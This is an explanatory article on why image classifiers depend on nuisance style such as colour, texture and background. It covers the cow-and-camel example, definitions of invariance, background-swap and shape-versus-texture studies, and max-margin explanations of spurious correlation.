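# Invariance to nuisance style in deep learning: why image models depend on colour, texture and background, and whether varied training data cures it

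## What is nuisance style, and what does invariance to it mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". The label should depend on the animal, but it often also depends on the picture's colour, texture or background, so the same cow can get a different label when photographed in a different place. Machine-learning researchers call a factor a *nuisance* if it varies but should not affect the prediction, and call a model *invariant* to that factor if its predictions stay the same when the factor varies. Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, sort the methods for achieving invariance into two families: training on data in which the nuisance varies a lot, and training procedures that keep the nuisance out of the model's internal description of the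 input. Language models have a similar problem, since their answers can change with the layout of a prompt.

The *content* of an input is the part that should decide the answer, such as an animal's shape when the task is to name the animal. Its *style* is whatever can change without changing the right answer. Some research on art uses "style" to mean the look of an image. *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (Ngweta, Maity and colleagues, 2023) uses it more broadly, for factors with no causal relation to the outcome of interest, such as rotation and colour scheme. In this broader sense, the field behind a cow is also style.

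### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with the standard example, a thought experiment in which someone trains a classifier on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The classifier then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it achieved low error by telling green landscapes from beige ones.

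Some made-up numbers show how such a classifier can look good. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 |

A *feature* is any property of the input that a model can compute and use, such as the shape of the animal or the colour of the ground. A rule that uses only the ground, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, is right about 475 cows and 475 camels, or 95% of the images. It scores 0% on the 50 exceptions. In a region where the animals look the same but the proportions are reversed, with 25 cows on grass and 475 on sand, and 475 camels on grass and 25 on sand, the rule scores 5%, far worse than tossing a coin.

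A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere, such as the link between grass and "cow".

Training does not automatically rule this out. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, and training changes them so as to reduce the *training loss*, a score for how wrong the network's answers are on the training pictures. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. As Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, describe it, ERM pools all the training data and minimizes the average loss. The ground rule's mistakes affect one picture in twenty, so they weigh little in that average. (A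 rule based on shape would get all 1,000 right, of course, and it is not obvious why a network should use the ground at all when the shape is there to see. Networks often do.)

Average accuracy hides the problem, so researchers also measure accuracy by *group*. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for every combination of label and style, which gives the four cells of the table above. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group. For the ground rule it is 0% both before and after the proportions reverse, while the average falls from 95% to 5%. Worst-group accuracy is useful because the average can't fall below it, however the group sizes change. Sagawa and colleagues also found a gap between the two measures on bird photographs with swapped-in land and water backgrounds, where ordinary training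 gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

The floor holds only while the kinds of pictures within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests existing methods on the same bird data with a different mix of species in the smallest group, and most of them lose a good deal of worst-group accuracy.

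Counting by group works only if someone has already named the relevant style. The data can instead be divided into *environments*, batches gathered under one set of conditions, within which the link between style and label is fixed. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows pictured in one country stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another. This difference suggests that pasture is an unreliable sign of a cow, but the common practice of pooling and shuffling the pictures discards that information.

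### Two definitions of invariance

Write c for the content of a picture, s for its style and f for the classifier. The more direct definition of invariance is

f(c, s) = f(c, s′)

for every content c and every pair of styles s and s′. Take a picture of a cow, replace the pasture with a beach, leave everything else alone, and the answer must not change. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call the general version of this condition *counterfactual invariance*. In their notation f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the input that would have occurred if the irrelevant factor had taken the value z and all else had been the same. Their own examples are mostly about text: a program that judges whether a restaurant review is favourable should not change its verdict when "Mexican" becomes "Indian".

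The other definition makes no mention of altered pictures. Let Y be the true label, E the environment a picture came from, and φ(X) the features that a model computes from the input X. The features are invariant if

Y ⟂ E | φ(X),

which reads: the label is independent of the environment once the features are known. Equivalently, as in *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), the probability of each label given the features is the same in every environment. Call this *environmental invariance*. It is the idea behind invariant risk minimization, a training rule that seeks features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment.

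Suppose each of the two countries has as many camels as cows, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. If a picture shows grass, the chance that the animal is a cow is 80% in one country and 90% in the other. Knowing the country still helps to predict the label, so the ground fails the condition. Shape meets the condition, because the chance that a cow-shaped animal is a cow is 100% in both countries.

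The two definitions favour the same feature in this case, but they may not in others. Counterfactual invariance concerns only the classifier's answers, not the true labels, and checking it requires two versions of the same picture. Environmental invariance concerns how features relate to the true labels. Checking it requires labelled pictures from several environments, but no edited versions of them.

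Suppose 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand in both countries. The ground now passes the environmental test, because an animal on grass is a cow with 95% probability in either country. But a classifier that relies on the ground still changes its answer every time someone swaps grass for sand. The test can rule out a feature only if the feature's relationship to the label differs between the available environments.

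Conversely, a detector that uses only content satisfies counterfactual invariance perfectly but can still fail the environmental condition if the mix of animals changes. For example, a shape detector that ignores the ground might correctly identify 90% of cows and 90% of camels. In a country where half the animals are cows, 90% of the animals it labels "cow" are cows. In a country with 100 cows and 900 camels, it labels 90 cows and 90 camels "cow", so only half of those labels are correct.

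A model can meet either definition and still be inaccurate. A classifier that labels every image "cow" never changes its answer when the style changes. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) points out that a model can also satisfy environmental invariance by mapping every input to the same value (provided the share of cows does not vary between environments). Practical methods therefore aim for both invariance and accuracy.

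Another difficulty with counterfactual invariance is that ordinary datasets rarely contain the same cow on both grass and sand. Veitch and colleagues derived a substitute condition that needs no such pairs. A counterfactually invariant classifier's predictions must be statistically independent of the style, either across all inputs or among inputs with the same label, depending on how the data were generated. They trained text classifiers to satisfy the appropriate condition and found that this brought the classifiers close to counterfactual invariance. But they also point out that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of independence conditions limits how often predictions change when the style does.

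A variation on one of their constructions illustrates this. Suppose half the animals face left and half face right, regardless of species and ground. A classifier answers "cow" for left-facing animals on grass and right-facing animals on sand, and "camel" for the rest. It answers "cow" for half the pictures on each ground, so its predictions are independent of the ground. Yet changing the ground reverses every answer. Nobody would build this classifier on purpose, but it shows that the only sure test of counterfactual invariance is to change the style and see whether the answer changes.

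### When the style was never linked to the label

In the cow example, the style predicted the label during training but not afterwards. A model can also fail because of a style that never predicted the label. If every animal at test time stands in snow, the rule based on the ground doesn't determine a label, and a network trained only on images with grass and sand may give arbitrary outputs.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give the two situations names and measures. *Correlation shift* is a change in how style values go with labels. *Diversity shift* comes from style values that occur in training or at test but not in both. Let p stand for probabilities in training and q for probabilities at test. For a style with a countable set of values, their measures come to

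D_div = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|, summed over the values found on one side only, and

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(s)·q(s)) · Σ |p(y|s) − q(y|s)|, where the outer sum runs over the values of s that occur under both p and q, and the inner sum runs over the labels y.

D_div and D_cor both lie between 0 and 1. When the proportions of cows and camels on each background reverse, grass and sand each still make up half the pictures, so D_div is 0. The chance of "cow" given grass drops from 0.95 to 0.05, with matching changes for the other combinations, so D_cor is 0.9. Moving all the animals to snow gives D_div = 1 and D_cor = 0.

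The distinction affects which remedy works. Collecting equal numbers of cows and camels on grass and on sand would break the spurious correlation, but it would add no pictures with snow. The definitions of invariance also differ in whether they cover snow. Counterfactual invariance does if the range of styles s includes it, whereas comparing pastures and deserts gives no information about how features behave in snow.

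Nagarajan and colleagues tested a style change of this kind by simulating a camera fault. They added a line to one colour channel of every training image in a standard set of small photographs, then made the line brighter in the test images. The line carried no information about the label, but the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, fell by at least 27%.

Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs is harder to classify. Most of the training pictures had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, and the tint did not depend on the species. Accuracy fell by at least 20% when every test picture had a green tint. If tint is the only style that counts, D_cor is zero, since neither tint was linked to a species. D_div is above zero, but only because the blue tint is missing at test, since the green one had occurred in training. They trace the drop to a correlation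 between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would notice by eye. A style described as "never linked to the label" may therefore have a link that no human has spotted.

### The task decides what counts as style

A surveyor of grazing land could use the same 1,000 photographs for a program that identifies the type of ground. For that task, the grass is content and the cow is a nuisance.

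Colour is the usual example in practice, and whether it is a nuisance depends on the task. It should make no difference to whether an animal is a cow, but it may be the main evidence that fruit is ripe. In *A Novel Public Dataset for Strawberry (Fragaria × Ananassa) Ripeness Detection*, Yurdakul, Baştuğ and colleagues (2026) define ripeness by how much of a strawberry's visible surface is red: less than 10% is unripe, 10% to 90% is semi-ripe, and more than 90% is fully ripe. A model that ignored colour could hardly do the task. But they also took their pictures in direct sun, partial shade and diffuse light, with two cameras on automatic white balance, so the same pixels mix the redness of the berry, which is content, with the colour cast of the light, which is style.

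Colour does not always indicate ripeness. *Automated fruit maturity grading using deep learning with feature fusion* (Kripa and Jeyalakshmi, 2026) studies a mango variety whose skin stays largely yellow as it ripens, which makes grading by eye unreliable.

Making a model invariant to the wrong thing measurably reduces its accuracy. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied networks that learn without labels, by giving altered copies of one picture the same internal description. Invariance to colour generally helped the networks recognise broad classes of animal but made them worse at recognising many species of bird and flower. Training a network to disregard rotation as well reduced its accuracy at telling which way up a picture was from 61.1% to 43.3%, and at naming objects from 81.0% to 79.4%.

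Statistics alone may not settle which features are nuisances. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) uses a strict definition, in which a nuisance affects the input but is independent of the label. By that definition, the ground in the cow pictures is not a nuisance, because it predicts the label 95% of the time. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives a similar example from restaurant reviews. If people tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi, the word "pizza" is informative about whether a review is favourable, even though swapping the dish would not change the reviewer's opinion. Whether a model may use the word depends on what the model is for.

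Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, looked at how researchers make this judgement in 287 papers. Only 12 relied on a causal definition of "spurious". The most common objection to a correlation, in 126 papers, was that it would not carry over to new data, and in 104 it was that the correlation was irrelevant to the task. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intends. That seems right for the cow pictures, where nothing in the 1,000 images marks the animal as the subject. Someone has to supply that information by choosing which groups to count, which environments to keep separate, or which changes to a picture leave its label unchanged.

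## How much do image models depend on colour, texture and background?

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows, one in a pasture and two on beaches, through a commercial image-tagging service. For the pasture picture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For one beach picture, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for the other, its most specific label for the cow was "mammal". Three pictures prove little, but larger studies have measured the problem. Those from 2018 to 2023 tested networks that better ones have since replaced, so their exact figures are out of date. Their designs still matter because many recent tests either build on them or criticise them.

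### Animals in unfamiliar places

Beery and colleagues' main experiment used camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot and which take a picture when heat or movement sets them off. The background at each location hardly changes, so each location forms an environment in the sense defined above. The data were 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on other days at the same ten and at nine new locations. Its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both, so a change of species probably doesn't explain the gap.

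They then repeated the experiment with pictures cropped to the animal, which removed most of the scenery. The error rate fell to 8.14% in familiar places and 19.56% in new ones, so it was still more than twice as high in new places. A crop keeps the lighting, the camera's characteristics and any plants directly behind the animal. The network also no longer has to find a small animal in a large frame. The experiment therefore measures dependence on the place as a whole, of which the background is only one part.

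### Swapping the background

Isolating the background means changing it and leaving the object alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with pictures from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to train and compare image models. They grouped some of the classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect, cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one set of pictures the new background came from another picture of the same class, and in a second set it came from a random class. They define the background gap as

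gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the untouched pictures, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The same-class set is an important control because it shows that the mismatch between object and background accounts for only 6 of the 20 points lost with random backgrounds. The other 14 or so are lost even when the new background suits the object, and much of that loss probably comes from rough edges and other traces of the pasting.

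The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues tried training on finer classes and on more pictures, but neither removed much of the difference, and they could not fully explain it.

An average over random backgrounds also understates the effect of the worst ones. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, named the right class 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For about 35% of pictures, a network trained on unaltered pictures was right about the original but wrong once the object was pasted onto a random background. That figure includes any errors caused by the pasting itself, so it probably overstates how often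 the network needed the background. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, even though they were also better at guessing the class from the background alone.

Waterbirds is the dataset of bird pictures described earlier, on which ordinary training did far worse in the worst group than on average. Sagawa and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that there are enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

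The reported average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that set, so a network that misclassified all of them would lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy.

After ordinary training, the network classified nearly every training picture correctly, including the 56 rare ones. It had memorised those 56 without learning to recognise a new waterbird in a forest. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. At that point the network behaved much like the rule in the cow example that uses only the ground.

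Waterbirds has a deliberate link between style and label, as does Colored MNIST, a set of artificially tinted digits. Results on Waterbirds show how ordinary training responds to a 95% link, but not how often such links occur in datasets where nobody added them on purpose.

### Backgrounds that trigger a label on their own

ImageNet contains many spurious features. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched for harmful ones, meaning things that often accompany an object and are enough to trigger its label when the object is absent. For each class, they split the network's internal evidence for the label into components, then generated an image that strongly activated each one. If a component of "hummingbird" produced an image of a bird feeder with no bird, and the training pictures that activated it most also featured feeders, a human checker marked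 it as spurious.

Checking all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours, and after a second person reviewed the results, there were 322 such features in 230 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the feature without the object. Several ImageNet models labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, but the models still labelled them "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A bird feeder is plainly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures. Ordinary test accuracy would not expose the error, because it appears mainly in pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, which the test set does not contain.

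To compare models, they collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a real picture of the class as more likely to belong to that class than a picture with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. In their main comparison, models trained only on the standard 1,000 classes scored between 0.630 and 0.882. Models first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, in which bird feeders and some other spurious features have their own classes, scored between 0.893 and 0.921.

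Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers had mislabelled it. The collection therefore consists of hard cases, and these scores don't measure how often a model goes wrong in everyday use.

### Shape against texture

An object's texture can't be cut away as a background can, so Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) set texture against shape in the cue-conflict test, described in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, such as ResNet-50, builds up its description of a picture from small neighbouring regions.) They started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, such as animal skin or rows of bottles, and used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures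 with the shape of one thing and the texture of something else. One example is a cat with the skin of an elephant, which ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

People and networks chose among 16 categories, and the score was

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out of the calculation. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16), which means that all four sided with the texture more often than with the shape.

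The result became widely known as "texture bias", and the test became standard. But Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test on several grounds. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, so the picture shows more texture than shape. It also carries over colours and bits of outline from the texture picture, so a "texture" answer may be based on those instead. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have biased them towards shape. A more basic objection is that the test shows only which cue a model follows when cues conflict. The model may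 also depend on the other cue, or may follow the one it does merely because it is conspicuous.

They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted local shape, meaning the outlines of parts, by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. They tested 20 people and a range of networks using 800 pictures. The table gives accuracy as a share of what each scored on the original pictures.

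| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, newer training recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when a smoothing filter reduces the texture, but only 28% when the finer shuffle disrupts the local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. The comparison is uneven, however, because by their own measurements the filter leaves about half of the texture, while the shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Removing more of the texture might well have lowered the 80%.

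The 28% is strong evidence even without the comparison. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that recognised objects mainly by texture should have coped fairly well, and this one lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. (Some of that loss may come from the artificial edges between the pieces, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.)

The second and third rows of the table show that the same design can perform very differently under basic and newer training. The newer recipe distorts the training pictures in more varied ways and trains for longer, but it doesn't help every design equally. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two CNNs designed for efficiency, kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy when the local shape was disrupted.

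How much a model depends on colour and texture also varies with the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Performance fell considerably when they removed colour from all the medical datasets except chest X-rays, which are already grey, and when they reduced texture in all five aerial and satellite datasets. In these tasks colour and texture may be content rather than nuisance style, because the colour of a stained tissue sample can be part of the diagnosis and a field seen from above is mostly texture.

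Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question the cue-conflict score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The score, called shape bias, is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that recognises the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does a model that recognises them in 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise when a model gets worse at recognising textures without getting better at recognising shapes.

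This is a practical problem because most answers to the cue-conflict pictures match neither cue. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose from all the labels they had learned, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. People had trouble too, with agreement of 0.29 on the textures and 0.73 on the shapes, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

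Their replacement, called REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Half the classes are recognisable mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and half mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The images present each cue in as pure a form as possible. For N images, a model's sensitivity to a cue is

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i,

where r_i is the position of the right label in the model's ranking of all labels for image i. A right label in first place earns 1, in second place ½ and in hundredth place 1/100. The test gives separate scores for shape and texture, and dividing the texture score by the sum of the two gives a texture preference. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet this came to 0.49, or almost exactly even, where the cue-conflict pictures gave 0.77.

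Using the separate scores, Kim and colleagues also found that adversarial training, which teaches networks to withstand changes to a picture too small for people to see, had not made them more sensitive to either shape or texture. The cue-conflict test is misleading here because it makes these networks appear to have moved strongly towards shape.

Kim and colleagues picked classes in which one cue is distinctive and easy to recognise, so the even split (0.49) shows that a ResNet-50 can use either cue when it is clear. It doesn't show which cue the model would rely on more in an ordinary photograph that contains both.

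When style transfer put shape and texture in conflict, the older networks classified images by texture more often than people did, and nobody has overturned that observation. The broader claim, that these networks recognise objects by texture and largely ignore shape, has not held up. The basic ResNet50 is better described as relying more on small-scale detail, including the outlines of parts, than on the overall arrangement. Newer training has reduced the reliance on small-scale detail in several designs, and CLIP comes close to the human figures on all four of Burgert and colleagues' measures. For naming everyday objects, colour seems to matter least of the cues they tested.

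### Models tested in 2025 and 2026

Backgrounds still affect recent models. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them, including CNNs, CLIP and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others. Where earlier tests mostly asked whether a background fits or not, Bersch and colleagues measured how far it is from fitting. A trained classifier stores a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. Writing u_i and u_j for the lists of classes i and j, they define the distance between the classes as

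D_ij = 1 − cos(u_i, u_j),

where the cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They averaged this over ten classifiers, after putting the distances on a common scale. Then they took 1,137 scenes, erased the original object from each and inserted objects from other classes at every distance.

Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings, and it fell for all 35 models. Both sets of pictures were made by pasting, so any accuracy lost to the pasting itself largely cancels out, as in Xiao and colleagues' background gap. The decline remained after Bersch and colleagues accounted for the object's size, its position and visible seams. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020, because the earlier test had nine broad classes and this one uses ImageNet's full list, but they don't suggest that models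 have stopped depending on the background.

Models were about 12 to 16 percentage points less accurate when the object was shown on a plain background than in the original picture. When the object was erased, six representative models still named it 13.3% of the time on average, choosing from about 1,000 possible labels.

The decline does not apply to all mismatched scenes. With some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene. The decline also depends on the measure of distance used here, which reflects how image classifiers arrange their classes. Distances based on a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings gave a differently shaped curve.

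Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal workings of one vision transformer when it failed. In some failures, many patches indicated the right object, but the final answer was wrong. The right label was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these cases, which suggests that the background sometimes outweighs an object the model has found. But in most of the additional failures at greater distances, few patches indicated the object.

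Models that answer questions about pictures show a related weakness. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present and replaced the object named in each question with one that made the scene misleading. For a picture of a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?", and the correct answer was still yes. For a rural scene with a cow, "Is there a truck?" became "Is there a sheep?", and the correct answer was still no. Four models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions but between 58 and 61 on the new ones, on a measure for which random guessing gives about 50.

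Object size or visibility may explain part of the drop, although Li and colleagues attribute all of it to the mismatch between object and scene because the pictures are identical. The questions were about different objects, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller or harder to see than a bat. On their full benchmark of 2,000 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.55 and GPT-5 scored 78.61. The objects present in that benchmark were also chosen from the smaller ones in each picture, so the effects of size and surprise are hard to tell apart there too. GPT-5 has since had several successors, which may score differently.

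A more direct test is to show a model only the surroundings and ask whether the object is there. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the small open conversational model LLaVA-1.6-7B reported an absent object in 56% to 65% of pictures that contained only its usual background or some other associated cue. This is the same error as in the bird-feeder example. However, *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that the scene helps such models when an object belongs in it, but distracts them when it doesn't.

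A drop in accuracy on altered pictures does not prove that a model relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined CLIP-type models and traced many of their errors under such changes to general fragility rather than to a learned link with the background. In *RO-Bench* (2025), which edits videos, changing the style or the background harmed the models' answers about equally, and much less than changing the objects did.

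In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) recoloured 493 pictures, each paired with a question whose answer didn't depend on colour. They made nine versions of each picture by shifting the hues of the whole picture, the part the question concerned, or the largest unrelated part. A model got credit for a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions. Among the 32 models tested, LLaVA-OV-0.5B did this for 38.7% of the pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 74.4% and InternVL2.5-26B for 83.0%. Recolouring broke a correct answer from InternVL2.5-26B on at most the remaining 17% of pictures, because the model may have been wrong about some of the originals.

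When the question is about an object's colour, the background becomes the nuisance. In one test from *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), models were shown a single printed character on a coloured background and asked about the character's colour. The models often confused the object's colour with that of its surroundings.

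## Why does training pick up style when the object alone would do?

A network that used only shape would fit the cow and camel pictures better than one that used only the ground. Researchers have several explanations for why networks use the ground anyway. Each explanation holds under different conditions, and ordinary photographs probably meet the conditions for more than one.

### Unclear content and complicated content

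The simplest explanation is that the object alone is not always enough, because animals can be blurred, distant or half hidden. Suppose a network can identify the animal correctly from its shape in 90% of pictures, the background matches the label in 95%, and the errors are independent. When shape and background disagree, the background is right about twice as often (in 9.5% of all pictures, against 4.5%). The most accurate rule for these data therefore follows the background, and ordinary training is working as designed if it produces that rule.

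This explanation fails when the content fully determines the label. A bird's body always determines whether it is a waterbird, yet networks trained on the Waterbirds images still rely on the background. Nagarajan and colleagues make the same point with a model in which content and style each equal the label plus random noise. The best rule for predicting the label uses both, but it stops using style as the noise in the content shrinks to zero.

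Another explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. If all the positive examples lie to the right of a point and all the negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in seven bands, it needs six.

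They then joined pairs of small images together. In one class, a handwritten 0 sat above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a 1 sat above a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart almost perfectly, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But four standard networks trained on the joined images used only the digits. Shuffling the vehicles between the classes had no effect on their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

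Networks preferred simple features even when this lowered their accuracy. Shah and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which one simple feature could predict 95% of the labels and several seven-band features could each predict all of them. The networks relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new data. When the simple feature was removed, the same networks learned the others and scored 100%.

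Simplicity bias probably matters in real photographs, where the colour of the ground is easier to compute than the shape of an animal. But it explains reliance on style only when the content is more complicated than the style.

### Tasks that should be easy

Nagarajan and colleagues tried to remove every such reason for a model to rely on style. In their "easy-to-learn" tasks, the content fully determines the label, looks the same in training and testing, and reaches the model separately from the style. The style takes only two values in training and, among examples with the same label, is unrelated to the content.

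One task was to separate handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from digits from 5 to 9. Each digit was represented by 50,000 numbers, enough for a straight boundary to separate the two classes, plus one more number to stand for a background colour. At test time, the colour always pointed to the wrong class. The stronger the link between colour and class in training, the lower the test accuracy.

The model here was a *linear classifier*, which multiplies each feature by a number called a weight, adds up the results and answers according to whether the total is positive or negative. Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the style s be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. With content features c, the total is

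h = w_c·c + w_s·s + b,

where w_c and w_s are the weights on content and style, and b is a constant. The *margin* of an example is y·h, which is positive if the answer is right and larger if it is right by more. The *norm* of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Usually many sets of weights classify all the training data correctly. The *max-margin classifier* is the one with the smallest norm among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. On a linear model with one of the standard losses, it approaches the max-margin classifier if it runs for long enough.

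The simplest version of the cow and camel data has a single content number c, which equals the label, and only four kinds of example. Cows on grass and camels on sand require w_c + w_s ≥ 1, and the exceptions require w_c − w_s ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, so the max-margin classifier ignores the ground completely, even if only one picture in a million is an exception.

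Training on this four-point dataset does not produce the failure seen with the photographs, even though both contain the same spurious correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the difference to two properties of training data, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

### Geometric skew: a few exceptions are cheap to fit

Real content is not a single number that equals the label. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm a linear classifier needs to fit the data using only content grows with the number of training examples. They suspect that larger datasets contain more difficult examples, but they treat the growth as an observation and don't explain it. Fitting only the few exceptions therefore takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole dataset. This gap is the *geometric skew*.

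Suppose that fitting all 1,000 cow and camel pictures from content takes weights with a norm of 50, but fitting only the 50 exceptions takes a norm of 2. One option is to use content for everything, at a norm of 50. Another is to set the style weight to 1, so that the ground alone gives each of the 950 ordinary pictures a margin of 1. For the exceptions the ground now contributes −1, so the content has to contribute 2. Doubling the weights that fit the exceptions achieves this, at a norm of 4. The combined norm is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, which is far below 50. (This assumes that the content weights don't push any ordinary picture towards the wrong answer. In their data, adding that requirement barely changed the norm.)

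The same numbers give a lower bound on the style weight w_s. The ground can add at most w_s to any margin, so the content has to supply at least 1 − w_s for every picture, which takes a norm of at least 50(1 − w_s). The max-margin classifier's norm is at most 4.1, so w_s must be at least 0.92.

Nagarajan and colleagues' first theorem covers every easy-to-learn task. Write r for the norm needed to fit the exceptions divided by the norm needed to fit everything, using content alone in both cases. Leaving out some small correction terms, the style weight of the max-margin classifier satisfies

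1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

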